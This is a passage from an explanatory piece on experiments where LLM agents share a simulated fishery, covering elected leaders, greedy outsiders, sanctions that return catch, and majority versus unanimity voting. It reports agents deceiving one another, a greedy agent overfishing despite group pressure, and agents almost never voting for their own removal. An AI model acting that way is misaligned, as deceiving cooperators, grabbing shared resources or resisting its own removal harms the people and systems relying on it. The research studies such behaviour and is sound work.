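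The first and last rows differ in more than the election. A group without a leader had eight neutral agents, whereas a group with an election had four candidates with assigned attitudes. Altruistic and prosocial candidates usually caught less than their sustainable share, so the lake could have lasted longer even if nobody had listened to them. The mix of candidates clearly mattered. When Faulkner and colleagues let GPT-4o agents deceive one another, groups with mostly generous candidates lasted all six cycles, while those with mostly selfish candidates averaged 1.8 cycles under the same voting rule.

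However, the candidates' own restraint is probably not the full explanation. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, most agents were neutral voters. These groups collapsed in the first cycle without a leader but lasted 5.6 cycles on average with elections, so the voters must have held back too. They may have followed the leader because they had elected it, or because they learned from its plan how much they could safely catch. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the same candidates and plans but choosing the winner at random in half of the runs.

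### Making a greedy agent give back its catch

Plans and norms offer little protection against an agent that ignores them. In the fishing experiments in *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), one greedy outsider was enough to empty the lake within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the others. The agents were then allowed to vote to sanction someone. If a majority agreed, the software immediately returned that agent's catch to the lake. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs per condition (p < 0.015).

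Expelling the outsider and returning its catch after a delay were both less effective. The way fish reproduce can explain both results. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, four agents take 10 tons each and an outsider takes 50, leaving 10.

- If the agents return the 50 tons at once, the lake holds 60, which grow back to the full 100.
- If they return it a month later, the 10 tons have grown to 20 and the lake then holds 70, because the confiscated fish missed a breeding season.
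- If they only expel the outsider, the lake has 20 tons the next month, and the remaining four would have to stop fishing for three months before it was full again.

If the outsider had taken all 60 tons that the others left, expelling it would have achieved nothing. Returning the catch repairs the damage even if the threat of losing it does not deter the outsider.

Social pressure failed except among Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, which partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. The researchers conclude that formal enforcement works because it does not depend on how agents respond to one another socially. Enforcement still depends on how they vote, however. In a group of five, four agents can outvote one greedy agent, but three greedy agents could block every sanction or even use sanctions against the two that held back.

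The large improvement is stronger evidence for the sanction than for majority voting. A rule that automatically returned any catch above the limit might have worked at least as well, since agents would not have to notice the offence and agree on it. Voting could help in cases that a fixed rule would handle badly, such as when an agent overfishes because it misunderstood the limit.

### What requiring unanimity could change

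Rehm lists other voting thresholds as untested. Under unanimity, a greedy outsider with a vote could veto every sanction against itself, and the fishery would again rely on social pressure. Laws that remove a member would also need that member's consent. In the experiment with edited laws, agents approved their own immediate removal only 3 per cent of the time when their name was on the ballot.

For ordinary catch limits, the effect of requiring unanimity would depend on how similarly the agents vote. About 35 per cent of the proposed limits passed under majority rule. If five agents had voted independently, each would have had to approve about 42 per cent of the proposals to produce that result, and only about 1 per cent would have won all five votes. If copies of a model always voted alike, the same 35 per cent would have passed under a unanimity rule too.

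A veto could also protect a good law once the agents had adopted it. If repeal required a unanimous vote, one careful agent could keep a catch limit that the other four wanted to abandon.

A proper test of majority rule against unanimity would rerun the game under each rule, with the same models, scarcity, sanctions and information on the ballot. An experimenter could start by checking which laws passed by majority would also have passed under unanimity, but agents might write different laws if they knew they needed every vote. The human proposers in Miller and Vanberg's bargaining experiment made different offers under the two rules.
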